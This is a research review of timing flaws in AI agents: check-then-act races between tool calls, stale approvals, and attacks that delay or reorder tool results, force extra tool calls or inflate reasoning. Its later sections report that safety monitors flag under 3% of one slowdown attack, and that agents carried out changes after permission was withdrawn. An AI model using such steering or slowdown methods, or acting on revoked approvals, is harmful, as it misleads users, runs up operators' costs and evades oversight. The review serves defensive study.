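Lilienthal and Hong built TOCTOU-Bench, published in August 2025, to find out how common such gaps are. They started from AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and Slack (workplace chat) environments. They removed the tasks designed to test prompt injection and those that needed only one tool call, which left 66.

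They then labelled each task by hand, using the user's request and AgentDojo's reference sequence of calls. A task counted as vulnerable if one call read something, a later call depended on it staying the same, and it could change between the two calls. They found this pattern in 56 of the 66 tasks.

The label marks only a possible flaw. Lilienthal and Hong did not change any data between calls, so the figure doesn't show how often an agent would do harm or whether an attacker could make the necessary change. A high count was also likely because most office tasks involve reading something before changing something. In one sequence that their software flagged, the agent listed the Slack channels, found the one where Alice had asked about her coffee mug, and replied there. The channels could change before the reply, but that would do little harm.

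### Three defences with modest results

Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences with GPT-4o. The first, prompt rewriting, changes the user's request before the agent plans. For example, a request to check whether a file exists and then open it becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at that moment. Rewriting reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53 out of 66, and no safe task became vulnerable. They attribute the small effect to the explicit wording of the tasks, which left the agent little choice of tools. The available tools may also limit the effect, since an agent that should book an hour only if it is free needs a tool that checks and books in one operation.

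Another defence monitors the sequence of calls. GPT-4o first reads the tools' descriptions and marks every ordered pair in which the first tool might read something that the second then changes. If the agent is about to complete a marked pair, the monitor stops it and alerts the user. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable cases on AgentDojo's reference sequences and 14% on the sequences that GPT-4o planned. Its AUC was 0.62 and 0.57 respectively, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection.

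A tool's description is a poor basis for detecting vulnerable pairs of calls because it covers only what the tool does in general. Whether a pair is vulnerable depends on which file or page each call names and whether the later call relies on the earlier one. The hand labels took the request and the plan into account, but the monitor did not, which can also lead it to raise false alarms. In one published log, the agent read an employee's blog and then posted a list of hobbies on the company's website. The monitor flagged the two calls as reading and then changing the same page, although they concerned different sites.

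The remaining defence, tool fusing, replaces a marked pair with a single tool that performs both operations. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap between the two operations from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before the second operation.

The shorter gap may protect less than it seems to. In the published logs, the software inserts the fused tool after the agent has read the data and written its message. The fused tool reads the data again just before posting, but the message still depends on the earlier reading. Lilienthal and Hong do not describe any comparison between the two readings, and without one, the software can't use the second reading to detect that the message is out of date. A useful fused tool for the calendar would check that the hour was still free and refuse to book it if not.

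Together, the three defences reduced the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. The 12% is surprisingly low, given that 55 of the 66 plans (83%) were labelled vulnerable by hand. It may include only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about eight runs, or 12% of 66. If so, the defences reduced the count from about eight runs to five, and both figures leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

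### Writes that carry a condition

Databases and web services have long had a stronger remedy, the conditional write. In its most common form, the service gives each record a version number that rises with every change. To change a record, a program sends the version number it read along with the change, and the service refuses if the number has risen since. The service performs the check and the write as one atomic operation, so no other change can happen between them. The HTTP standard has included such requests since 1999, as Khan (2026) notes in *S-Bus*.

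*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses version numbers to coordinate coding agents that share files. If an agent submits an outdated edit, the software rejects it and returns the current file with a list of the changes. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

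Version numbers have a drawback, because harmless changes raise them just as harmful ones do. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this on the PostgreSQL database, using 16 operations such as deleting a file, granting a role and releasing a data snapshot for use. Before each write, they made either a harmful change, such as a failed validation of the snapshot, or a harmless one, such as an audit update. They made the change happen at the most damaging moment that each defence allowed.

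| Defence | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked a write | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Write only if the version matches | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Write only if stated conditions hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Lock the record, check, then write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

A separate check did no better than having no check, because the harmful change came just after it. When the changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of all attempts with the check ended in an unsafe write. The check leaves a window of well under a millisecond, which is hard to hit by chance, but an attacker with enough attempts could still exploit it.

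The 80% in the table reflects the mix of changes that Zheng and colleagues chose. A version check blocks a write after any change to the record, so how often it blocks writes in practice depends on how often other people and programs edit that record.

Stating the conditions avoids this drawback. For the snapshot, the database checks that validation has passed and that nobody has already released the snapshot, and it ignores the audit update. However, someone has to think of every condition in advance. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions did not cover, such as an expired approval, and all five got past the check. The version check caught three of them because the record had changed. A calendar agent could have the same problem if its booking depended on the colleague's hour being free but not on the room being free.

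Conditions that involve several records need more care. In one test, the agent was about to delete a file when another job began to use it. A check for such jobs in the delete command worked if the job had already registered its use, but failed in all 100 trials where the two operations overlapped. Requiring both operations to lock the file's record first made the deletion safe in every trial and raised the median time only from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

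Zheng and colleagues found that 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes when the model supplied the version number, and none did when the agent's software recorded it. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, gave a different number from the one it had seen. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, so the check passed.

An agent may repeat an action that was refused. Four small open models repeated the unsafe action in 48.2% of cases when they learned only that the version had changed and received a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate fell to 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and its current value. The database would still reject a repeated write, but a clear message saves work and makes the agent more likely to look for another way to do the task.

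### Locks and the cost of waiting

A lock prevents others from changing a resource until its holder releases it. In Zheng and colleagues' test, the agent locked the record only after the model had decided what to do, so other programs waited about a millisecond at most. This lock protects the final check and the write, but to guarantee that nothing changes while the model is deciding, the agent would have to hold it for seconds or minutes.

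Locking each tool call separately does not prevent changes between calls, because the agent releases the lock while it plans. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) ran groups of four simulated agents that tried to change the same orders. Locking each call separately left 4.91 conflicts per run, compared with 4.97 without any protection. Locking the whole task prevented the conflicts but made agents wait even when they were working on different orders.

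Lyu and colleagues found that long locks also lead to deadlocks, in which two agents each wait for something that the other has locked. They tested ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, using DeepSeek's V4 Flash model. With locks, the agents deadlocked 0.81 times per trial, and running them side by side was only 4% faster than running them in turn. Letting both agents work freely and restarting one after a conflict was slower than running them in turn and used 83% more tokens. With no coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly.

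The best method for such agents also depends on the consequences of a conflict. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends locks where having to repeat the model's work would be a greater loss than the collaboration that the locks prevent.

Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, instead notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent decides what to correct. In one test, one agent was repairing a faulty software image on a cluster of machines while another created a trial copy of a service. The second agent had read the image's name before the repair, so it built its copy on the faulty image. When CoAgent notified it of the change, it corrected that one setting and kept the rest of its work. CoAgent was about 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another, but in 5 of 100 trials an agent misjudged whether a notice mattered to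 it.

CoAgent's notices cover only changes that pass through its own software. An attacker who edited a file by another route would trigger no notice and could ignore the locks that the agents use among themselves. A condition that the database enforces applies to every program that writes to it, so it is a better defence against an attacker.

### Undoing what an agent has done

A database transaction groups several operations so that either all of them take effect or none do. If one fails, the database undoes the others. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the idea to a whole agent task, whose effects become final only if the task meets its conditions.

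An agent usually can't roll back changes on someone else's service, but it can sometimes compensate for them with a new action, such as cancelling a hotel booking. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) runs these compensating actions in reverse order after a failure. CoAgent's tools prepare for compensation before they act. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy, because the data couldn't otherwise be restored.

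Such preparation doesn't work for an email that has reached its recipient. Lyu and colleagues put completed payments in the same category. A refund may return the money, but it is a new payment that someone else has to agree to make. A cancelled booking may still incur a fee.

The alternative is to hold these actions back until the rest of the task is ready. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Cordon*, and Mohammadi and colleagues tested it with emails. Their software, Atomix, queues each email and sends it only when the transaction completes. If data that the agent read has changed by then, Atomix can cancel the transaction and discard the email. In 500 trials where the email should not have gone out, Atomix sent none, while a system that relied on compensation sent 400. But Atomix depends on developers to identify irreversible actions, and it sent 300 emails when Mohammadi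 and colleagues deliberately misclassified the email tool.

Holding actions back also can't guarantee that either both of two actions happen or neither does. If a task ends with a payment through one service and an email through another, the payment may succeed and the email fail. Mohammadi and colleagues note that only the services could prevent this, by agreeing on a shared procedure.

### Approvals that go out of date

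The permission to act may change between two calls. *Approved Too Late* (2026) distinguishes whether an action is acceptable when someone checks it from whether the approval is still valid when the action takes effect. Version numbers don't help establish whether the approval is still valid if it is stored separately. In an example from *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), an agent prepares to release software and the owner then withdraws permission. The software has not changed, so a version check passes and the release goes ahead.

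Santos-Grueiro found that two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and OpenHands, did not reread an approval when they ran the approved call. Benchmarks can also miss this problem. Four models each completed three customer-service tasks after the permission was no longer valid, and the official scoring gave all 12 runs full marks because it checked only the final database.

Models can respond well to a withdrawn approval if they learn of it in time. In another test, the instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During the task, either the approval or one of its conditions changed. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended in an unauthorised change.

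| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Some of the changes were impossible to discover without a signal, so the numbers in the first column don't reflect only the models' mistakes. The status tool helped only when a model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 12 and Qwen2.5-7B in none. Most of Qwen's failures after a notice occurred because it had requested the change before the notice could arrive.

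Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service making the change check the approval in the same atomic operation. If another service holds the approval, that service can issue a permit for one exact action, which works once and soon expires. If the owner withdraws the approval after the permit is issued, the action can still go ahead until the permit expires.

### Race flaws in released products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories about approval flaws in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all of which the vendors had fixed. In five of them, something changed after the approval. In the other 12, the product ran something the approval had never covered, so timing played no part.

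One of the five concerned Cursor, an AI code editor. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), Cursor kept trusting an approved tool server's configuration after someone had edited it. An attacker needed write access to the configuration, for example through a shared code repository, but did not need to time the edit precisely, because the approval never expired. Version 1.3 fixed the flaw.

Three more concerned OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on a user's machines:

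- The approval covered a command that ran a script, but not the script's contents, as GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) explains. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.3.8* lists the versions before 2026.3.8 as affected.
- The approval covered a command's name but not the program that the name referred to. GitLab's *GHSA-q399-23r3-hfx4* (2026) gives 2026.3.1 as the fixed version.
- OpenClaw checked the working directory at approval but looked it up again when it ran the command. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.2.25* lists the versions before 2026.2.25 as affected.

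In the fifth case, OpenClaw ran a queued action after its owner had tightened the rules. Each vendor's fix checks one fact, usually when the action runs. This closes the reported flaw, but an approval might depend on other facts that remain unchecked.

OpenClaw also had a classic file race that did not involve an approval. GCVE's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.3.31* (2026) reports that OpenClaw checked a file's path and read the file in separate steps, which let an attacker make it read files outside its permitted area. Version 2026.3.31 fixed this.

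A flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is harder to classify. Until version 1.0.111, the agent could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted a dialog about trusting that project. Rashidi describes this as a race between a check and an action, but its official classification is code injection. The code could run before the user had answered, so the flaw didn't depend on anything changing after the check.

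## The order in which tool results arrive

In the attacks described so far, something the agent relies on changes before its action takes effect. An attacker can also influence an agent's decision by only delaying tool results, without changing any facts. The delay can change the order in which the agent reads the results of parallel calls, and a language model's decision can depend on that order.

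The software around the model determines whether the model reads tool results in the order the calls finish. Anthropic's developer page *Parallel tool use* lets an application run the calls in any order but requires it to return all the results together in the next message, so the model reads none of them until the slowest call has finished. The page's sample code lists the results in the order of the calls, but the written rules require only an identifier that links each result to its call. An application could follow those rules and still let completion times set the order by adding each result to the message as its call finished.

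Other software passes each result to the model separately. Google's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* describes voice agents in which the model keeps talking while functions run in the background, and the application sends it each result when that function finishes. *Concurrency without Model Changes* (2026) presents a system that adds finished results to the model's context between turns, so the model can continue without waiting for slower ones. In both designs, a slow source's result appears later in the context, perhaps after the model has made some choices.

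### Moving one report to the end

In one of Moafi and Vashagh's tasks, an agent chooses between options for planting trees after reading four reports, on equity, heat, survival and cost. The equity report normally arrives first and the cost report last. If the four reports finish after 50, 100, 150 and 200 milliseconds, delaying the equity report by 151 milliseconds makes it arrive last. The agent still receives all four reports unchanged. The model Qwen3 chose the attacker's preferred option in none of 30 trials when the equity report arrived first, and in all 30 trials when it arrived last.

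The threat model fits in one line. Let *t*ᵢ be the time at which result *i* would normally finish, δᵢ the delay that the attacker adds, and *D* the longest delay that the agent's software tolerates. The result then arrives at

*t*ᵢ′ = *t*ᵢ + δᵢ, where 0 ≤ δᵢ ≤ *D*.

An attacker who can delay each tool result by up to *D* can move a result forward only by holding back the ones ahead of it. Two results can therefore change places only if they would normally finish less than *D* apart. If *D* is longer than the gap between the fastest and slowest results, the attacker can hold results back until the slowest is ready, then release them all in any order.

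An integrity check still passes, because a report's cryptographic hash doesn't depend on when the report arrived or which others came before it. A check for missing or duplicated reports would also pass, because each report arrives exactly once.

The model's prompt contains neither timestamps nor delays, so the length of a delay matters only because it affects the order of the results. Moafi and Vashagh confirmed that completion times of a fraction of a second and of several seconds led to identical prompts when the order was the same. However, changing the order is harder for an attacker when the results finish further apart. If the first report finished after 2.35 seconds and the last after 7.9, moving the first to the end would take a delay of more than 5.5 seconds, which a time limit on the tool might not allow.

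### Order sensitivity and steering

Changing the order of tool results may change a model's decision without moving it towards the option the attacker wants. Order sensitivity covers any change in the decision caused by the order, while steering covers only a change towards an option chosen in advance.

The target-selection rate measures steering. For a given order π, it is

TSR(π) = *k* / *N*,

where *N* is the number of trials with that order and *k* is the number in which the agent chose the target. The effect of an attack is the rate under the attacker's order minus the rate under the natural one. A negative result means that the attack pushed the agent away from the target.

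To measure order sensitivity, Moafi and Vashagh use the mutual information between the order Π and the decision *Y*, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other:

*I*(Π; *Y*) = Σ *p*(π, *y*) log₂ [ *p*(π, *y*) / (*p*(π) *p*(*y*)) ].

The sum runs over every order π and every decision *y*. If the order makes no difference, *p*(π, *y*) equals *p*(π) *p*(*y*), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. If a model chose two options equally often and the order fully determined the choice, the total would be 1 bit. The measure does not depend on which option the attacker wants.

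### Which models moved

The experiments covered six models and six invented tasks, though not every model did every task. In each trial, the agent received the reports one at a time and after each one made a choice that it could revise later. The table shows the target-selection rate in percent, first under the natural order and then under one fixed attack order for each task, with 30 trials per order.

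| Model | Cloud backup | Shipping partner | Software release | Microgrid | Tree planting | Water supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 → 83 | 10 → 67 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | – | 57 → 93 | 80 → 90 | 3 → 3 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 → 7 | 100 → 80 | 93 → 90 | 10 → 30 | 47 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 → 13 | 13 → 20 | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen3 | – | – | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 |
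| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47 → 93 | 0 → 0 | 20 → 90 | 13 → 67 | 93 → 77 | 100 → 100 |

The attack raised the rate at which Qwen3 chose the target from 0% to 100% in three tasks and to 70% in the fourth. No other model responded as consistently. Gemini chose the target more often in the tree-planting task but almost stopped choosing it in the cloud-backup task. In the water-supply task, three models already chose the target every time, so the attack could not raise their rates.

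The four right-hand columns are better evidence because Moafi and Vashagh fixed those attack orders without looking at any outcomes. They chose the orders for cloud backup and shipping using GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol's large shifts in those tasks are less surprising. Of the 16 combinations in the newer tasks, eight moved significantly towards the target, each by at least 37 points. Smaller changes could be due to chance. For example, Gemini's 20-point rise in the microgrid task has a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 39 points.

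For tree planting, they also ran all 24 possible orders, ten times each.

| Model | Mutual information (bits) | After subtracting the chance level | Two decisions differ, same order | Two decisions differ, different orders | Lowest and highest target rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.15 | 0.07 | 10% | 13% | 0–40% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.49 | 0.40 | 9% | 30% | 0–100% |
| Qwen3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 7% | 52% | 0–100% |
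| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 27% | 47% | 0–100% |

A small sample shows some mutual information even when the order has no effect. Moafi and Vashagh estimated this chance level by shuffling the order labels among the trials. Correcting for it removes about half of Terra's figure, though the remainder is still statistically significant.

One number can't describe both how much a model's decision depends on the order of tool results and how far an attacker can steer it towards a target by changing that order. Claude's decision depended heavily on the order, and under some orders it never chose the target. But it already chose the target in 93% of trials under the natural order, so an attacker could raise that rate only slightly.

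A fixed order can also fail to expose a weakness. The fixed order for tree planting left Terra's rate at 3%. Choosing an order after observing each model's decisions raised Terra's rate from 0% to 60% in 30 new trials, Gemini's from 37% to 100% and Qwen3's from 0% to 97%. For Claude, no order did better than the natural one. Terra had never exceeded 40% in the earlier test of all 24 orders, so ten trials per order give only a rough estimate. To choose an order this way, an attacker has to see the agent's decisions, and the study does not establish how many they would need to see.

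The effect of reordering the reports depended on which report moved, and larger changes to the order did not reliably have larger effects. In tree-planting trials with zero to six pairs of reports in reversed order, Claude chose the target 87% of the time with no pairs reversed, 0% with three and 93% with all six. The fixed attack order also reverses three pairs, but Claude chose the target in 77% of trials with it. Qwen3 responded to the position of the equity report, while Gemini and Claude responded mostly to the positions of the heat and cost reports.

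The results only partly support the explanation that the agent forms an opinion from the first report and then defends it. Most changes to the provisional choice came after the second report, and the final decision rarely differed from the last provisional one. But the order also mattered when the model read all the reports in one prompt and had made no earlier choice. There, changing the order took Claude's choices of the target in cloud backup from none in ten trials to all ten. The prompts for the original tasks even told the models to weigh the evidence jointly and not to treat a report's position as a sign of its importance.

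### Decisions without a right answer

These experiments replayed reports in different orders and did not delay any live tool. They show how a model responds to a given order, but not whether an attacker could produce that order in a working system, where network delays vary and the natural order may differ between runs.

The tasks also have no correct option, so an agent that switches planting plans after reading the same reports is inconsistent, but its new choice can't be called wrong. These decisions may be unusually easy to sway, since each report favours something different and the model has to decide how much weight to give it. Some of the effects also depended on presentation. Relabelling the options lowered Gemini's target rate to 3% in one test, although rewording the prompts and reports left Qwen3's shift unchanged.

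In tree planting, removing one of the four reports almost eliminated the effect of order on Terra and Gemini, but reduced it by less than half for Qwen3 and Claude. This could mean order matters more when there is more evidence, but removing a report also changes the decision, and the two sets of trials were a month apart.

Studies of other tasks found much weaker effects of order alone. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models questions with known answers about invented facts. When the prompt contained all the evidence in full, starting with a document that supported the wrong answer had no detectable effect on nine of the models. The tenth, Qwen3-Next, adopted the wrong answer 7.5 points more often.

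Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, had two small models read 50 posts about remote work, five at a time, and then choose a company policy. Reordering the same posts had no detectable effect on either model. However, Gemma 4-e4b chose the same policy in all 300 trials whatever it read, so only Llama 3.2-3B could have shown an effect. Giving Llama a different selection of posts, which mostly favoured the office, changed 34 of its 50 decisions.

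If an agent acts before all its tool results have arrived, an attacker who can delay results but not remove them can still choose which ones the agent has when it acts.

### Four defences

Moafi and Vashagh tested four ways to stop the attacker from choosing the order. In all four, the agent's software waits until every result is in. What happens next differs:

- **Waiting for all results.** The model reads them together, in one prompt and in a fixed order.
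- **Random order.** The software shuffles the results before the model reads them.
- **Voting.** The model decides separately for each possible order, and the software accepts an option only if enough of the decisions agree. Otherwise it abstains.
- **Separate summaries.** The model summarises each result without seeing the others, then decides from the summaries in a fixed order.

With each defence, the attacker's delays no longer affect what the model reads. But the model still has to read the reports in some order or combination, which may itself favour the target. The table gives an example from tree planting for each defence, alongside the target rate under the undefended natural order.

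| Defence | Model | Natural order, undefended | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for all results | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 37% | 60% |
| Random order | Qwen3 | 0% | 40% |
| Voting | Qwen3 | 0% | 70% |
| Separate summaries | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 3% |

When the software waited for all the results, Gemini read the reports in their natural order, but together instead of one at a time. This may have made the target more attractive, although with 30 trials in each condition the difference could be chance. The figures for Qwen3 are clearer. About half of its 24 orders lead to the target, so picking an order at random often leads there too. If a narrow majority of the orders lead to the target, a vote can make a model that never chose it usually choose it. In the other 30% of cases, the vote abstained.

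The attacker gains from this only by luck, since the rate would be the same if nobody interfered. But the user may get a different decision than the agent would have made undisturbed. In the shipping task, Gemini chose the target in every trial under the natural order, while a vote over the six possible orders chose another option in eight of ten trials and abstained in two.

Separate summaries gave the best protection. Under the fixed attack, Gemini had chosen the target in 27 of 30 trials and Qwen3 in all 30, but neither chose it once separate summaries were used. Against the order chosen after observing the models, separate summaries kept every model except Terra at or below its natural rate of choosing the target, and Terra exceeded its rate by one trial.

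The method adds few model calls. It was planned to use five or six per decision, compared with five for the undefended agent and 24 for the vote. The more serious drawback is that it changes the agent's decisions when there is no attack. Gemini's distribution of choices moved by 0.30 in total variation, meaning that 30% of its choices shifted from some options to others. A model that summarises the cost report without reading the others may leave out a detail that matters when the reports are compared. Since the tasks have no right answer, the experiments can't show whether the new decisions were better or worse.

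Voting across every possible order becomes impractical with more results, because five results have 120 possible orders and six have 720. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) tested a smaller vote on models that judge whether an agent's proposed action should go ahead. Their software derives three orders of the evidence from secret keys, asks the judge about each and requires agreement. Contradictory decisions about the same request fell from 3–47% of proposals, depending on the judge, to at most 2%.

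The judge needed three calls instead of one and abstained on 5% to 65% of the proposals, which a person then has to review or the system has to refuse. The keys stay the same from one request to the next, because if the software drew new orders each time, someone could resubmit a refused request until a favourable set came up. The method takes the choice of order away from the person making the request. As Bounite and Iklassov note, it doesn't make an order-sensitive judge reliable, and a judge that often contradicts itself will often abstain.

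### Search agents that act before everything has arrived

Waiting for every result loses some of the speed of parallel calls. An agent that searches for information may instead start its next search as soon as the first results arrive. *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how arrival times then affect what the agent looks up.

One test question requires comparing the dates on which two film directors died. In two recorded runs, the agent received the same six documents in different orders and could search only once, after the second document arrived. In the first run, an early document named one of the directors, so the agent looked up his biography and found the date of his death. In the other run, that document came later, and the agent used its only search to find out who the director was. By the end, the agent had his name in both runs, but it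 had the date and answered correctly only in the first.

Ren and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on questions from three established benchmarks. They removed one necessary document from the six the agent received, so the agent had to search for it. They ran each question twice in each of eight arrival orders. They measured how much the retrieved documents differed between runs with different orders, then subtracted the difference between runs with the same order to account for the model's ordinary variation. When the agent decided after two results had arrived, the remaining difference was between 11.6 and 23.8 percentage points in all eight combinations of model and task.

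Sorting the documents did not help, because it can't add documents that haven't arrived. On one set of questions, the excess was 21.6 points when the model took notes on the first two documents as they arrived and 21.7 when it read those two together in a fixed order. When the agent waited for all six documents before its first decision, the excess was small, even if it read them in order of arrival.

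After an early search, the original order still affected the agent's next proposed step once all six documents had arrived. The step varied with the order by 5.5 to 14.7 points more than ordinary variation. Sometimes the order affected whether the agent proposed another search, and sometimes what it proposed to search for.

Waiting greatly improved accuracy on some tasks. On questions that compare two chains of facts, such as the one about the directors, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 59.5% to 89.8%, and it found the missing document in 79.6% of runs instead of 13.2%. On the other two benchmarks, accuracy did not clearly change. When GPT-5.6 Luna could search twice, it was slightly more accurate when it acted early, at 43.6% against 40.9%, but the documents it found still depended more on the order of results than when it waited. Measuring only accuracy would have missed this dependence.

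These experiments involved no attacker. They show that delays change what an agent looks up, but not that anyone could use delays to lead it to a chosen document. Xiao and Yu's results suggest that the order of evidence has more influence while an agent is still searching. When their agents had to open documents themselves, putting the document that supported the wrong answer at the top of the list made nine of the ten models adopt that answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 points. With that order, Claude Opus 5 opened the document with the right answer in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58 trials, but gave it in 43% of the others. This experiment varied the documents' positions on a results page, not their arrival times.

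Ren and colleagues propose Confluent Evidence Acquisition, a compromise between acting early and waiting for every result. The agent divides the question into subquestions and assigns each document to one of them. It starts work on a subquestion once all its documents have arrived, and reads them in a fixed order. If two subquestions need the only remaining search, a priority set in advance decides which gets it.

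When Ren and colleagues dropped the priority rule and gave the search to whichever subquestion's request came first, the documents retrieved varied by 21.6 points more, although each subquestion still produced much the same request. With the fixed priority, the variation due to arrival order stayed within 1 point of ordinary variation on all three benchmarks. Accuracy was about the same as when waiting for all the results. It was 12.6 points higher than when acting early on one benchmark, 3.6 points higher on another and unchanged on the third.

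In most of those tests, however, the method waited for all the documents, because the agent's plan contained only one subquestion. Of the 100 questions from each of the three benchmarks, only 38, 5 and 8 respectively had two. In a separate timing test where every question had two, GPT-5.6 Luna reached its first decision on a subquestion 8.7 seconds sooner than when it waited for all the documents. The final answer came only 0.8 seconds sooner, after 26.5 seconds instead of 27.3, because it still depended on the slower subquestion.

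## Induced waits and extra work, and deadlines

Moafi and Vashagh showed that a delay of a fraction of a second can reorder an agent's tool results. A slowdown attack uses longer delays, or extra work, to slow the agent itself but leaves its answer correct.

Such an attack can make someone pay for extra computation, delay the agent's action, and give the information behind that action more time to go out of date. These effects don't always occur together. A tool server that answers late delays the agent without adding computation. If the ticket agent does the extra work before it looks up the fare, it buys the ticket later, but the fare it relies on is no older than usual. If it does the work between the lookup and the purchase, the fare has more time to rise.

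Researchers have mostly measured the first effect, by counting tokens, tool calls or dollars. Some also report how long tasks took, but none of the attack studies below measured how old the agent's information was when it acted.

### Extra tool calls

Zhou and colleagues tested an attack in which the tool server's replies lead the agent to call the same tool several times and write a long text in each call. The server returns the genuine result only at the end, so the agent can still answer the user. They ran the attack against six models on 464 requests that normally need a single tool. The models' average output rose to between 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per request.

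Mistral Large had the largest relative increase, 658-fold, from 87 tokens to 57,255, partly because it normally wrote so little. On the other set of requests, Seed-32B wrote 85,037 tokens under attack, but this was only 66 times its usual 1,298.

Limiting each response to 16,384 tokens did not prevent this, because six calls allow up to 98,304 tokens in total. An older attack, which adds a distracting problem to the request and works within a single response, never averaged more than about 13,000 tokens.

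The answers stayed mostly correct. Without the attack, the models completed 84 to 100% of requests, depending on the model and the set of requests. With the attack, they both did the extra work and completed the request in 76 to 96% of cases.

The attack also slowed unrelated requests on the same machine to about half their usual speed, and to little more than a third in the worst case. An agent that never called the malicious tool could therefore act later too. The test used one machine handling 25 requests at a time, and a large provider's servers may cope better. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026), which studies attacks on the software that schedules models' work, found that most attacks aimed at the model itself work poorly in production.

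Li and Wang (2026), in *Sponge Tool Attack*, increased the number of tool calls by rewording the user's request while keeping its meaning. They tested six models on 1,775 questions, with a limit of either 15 or 40 tool calls per question. The rewording added between 0.9 and 3.6 calls on average. Accuracy rose slightly in one comparison and fell by less than 3 percentage points in the others.

The average increase was only a call or two, but some runs were long. With a limit of 15 calls, the share of questions on which Qwen2-VL-7B reached the limit rose by 26.5 percentage points. GPT-4.1-nano's choice of tools changed mainly in the middle and later stages of a run. If the extra calls also come late, after an agent's first readings, those readings would be older by the time it acts. However, the test questions involved no such action.

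Li and Wang's attacker sends the requests to run up the operator's bill. To delay someone else's purchase this way, an attacker would need to change the request between the user and the agent.

### Longer reasoning

*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest measurements of time. In this attack, the agent opens a web page whose text leads it to reason at length before returning to the user's task. The table shows the results for a shopping agent once it had opened the page.

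| Model | Usual task time | Task time under attack | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18 s | 170 s | 5.1 times as many | 92% → 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30 s | 325 s | 9.7 times as many | 95% → 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28 s | 310 s | 9.1 times as many | 96% → 96% |

Agents that handled email or ran operating-system commands slowed down by similar factors.

The attack first has to get the agent to open the page, which is harder without access to the model's internals. When the attack came through content that the shopping agent read, the agent opened the page 58% of the time with GPT-3.5-Turbo and no such access, and 95% of the time with Llama 3.1 70B and full access. The page's text then took effect in 82% of cases with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 92% with Llama. Multiplying the two rates, as the researchers suggest, gives rough overall success rates of 48% and 87%.

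The text stays in the agent's history, so it can also slow later steps. For a timing attack, the slowdown of each step may matter more than the total delay, because it lengthens the gap between the screenshot and the click. If relevant changes again occur once a minute on average, lengthening Xu's average gap of 6.5 seconds tenfold would raise the chance of a change during it from about 10% to 66%. This is only an illustration, since the gap and the slowdown come from different systems.

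### Paying for the same text again

A tool can also raise costs by returning long results. Each time an agent calls its model, it usually sends the earlier tool results again, and the provider charges for them again. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the formula. If the first prompt contains *P* tokens and each result adds *T*, the total input over *N* model calls is

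*N* *P* + *T* *N*(*N* − 1)/2.

With *P* and *T* both at 1,000 tokens, doubling the number of calls from ten to twenty nearly quadruples the input, from 55,000 tokens to 210,000.

In the study's tests, a tool that the user had already approved began to return padded results and prompt further calls. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40 at list prices, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive ordinary one. The study does not establish how much the attack delayed the agents' actions.

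### Why monitors miss the extra work

Each call in Zhou and colleagues' attack is valid and the final answer is usually right, so a monitor that checks only single calls or final answers has nothing to report. Two safety models examined the whole record of each run but flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, because they check for unsafe content and a long series of ordinary-looking calls contains none. Asking the agent's own model whether it should stop worked no better. Both kinds of monitor often caught the older attack, in which the distracting problem has no apparent connection to the task.

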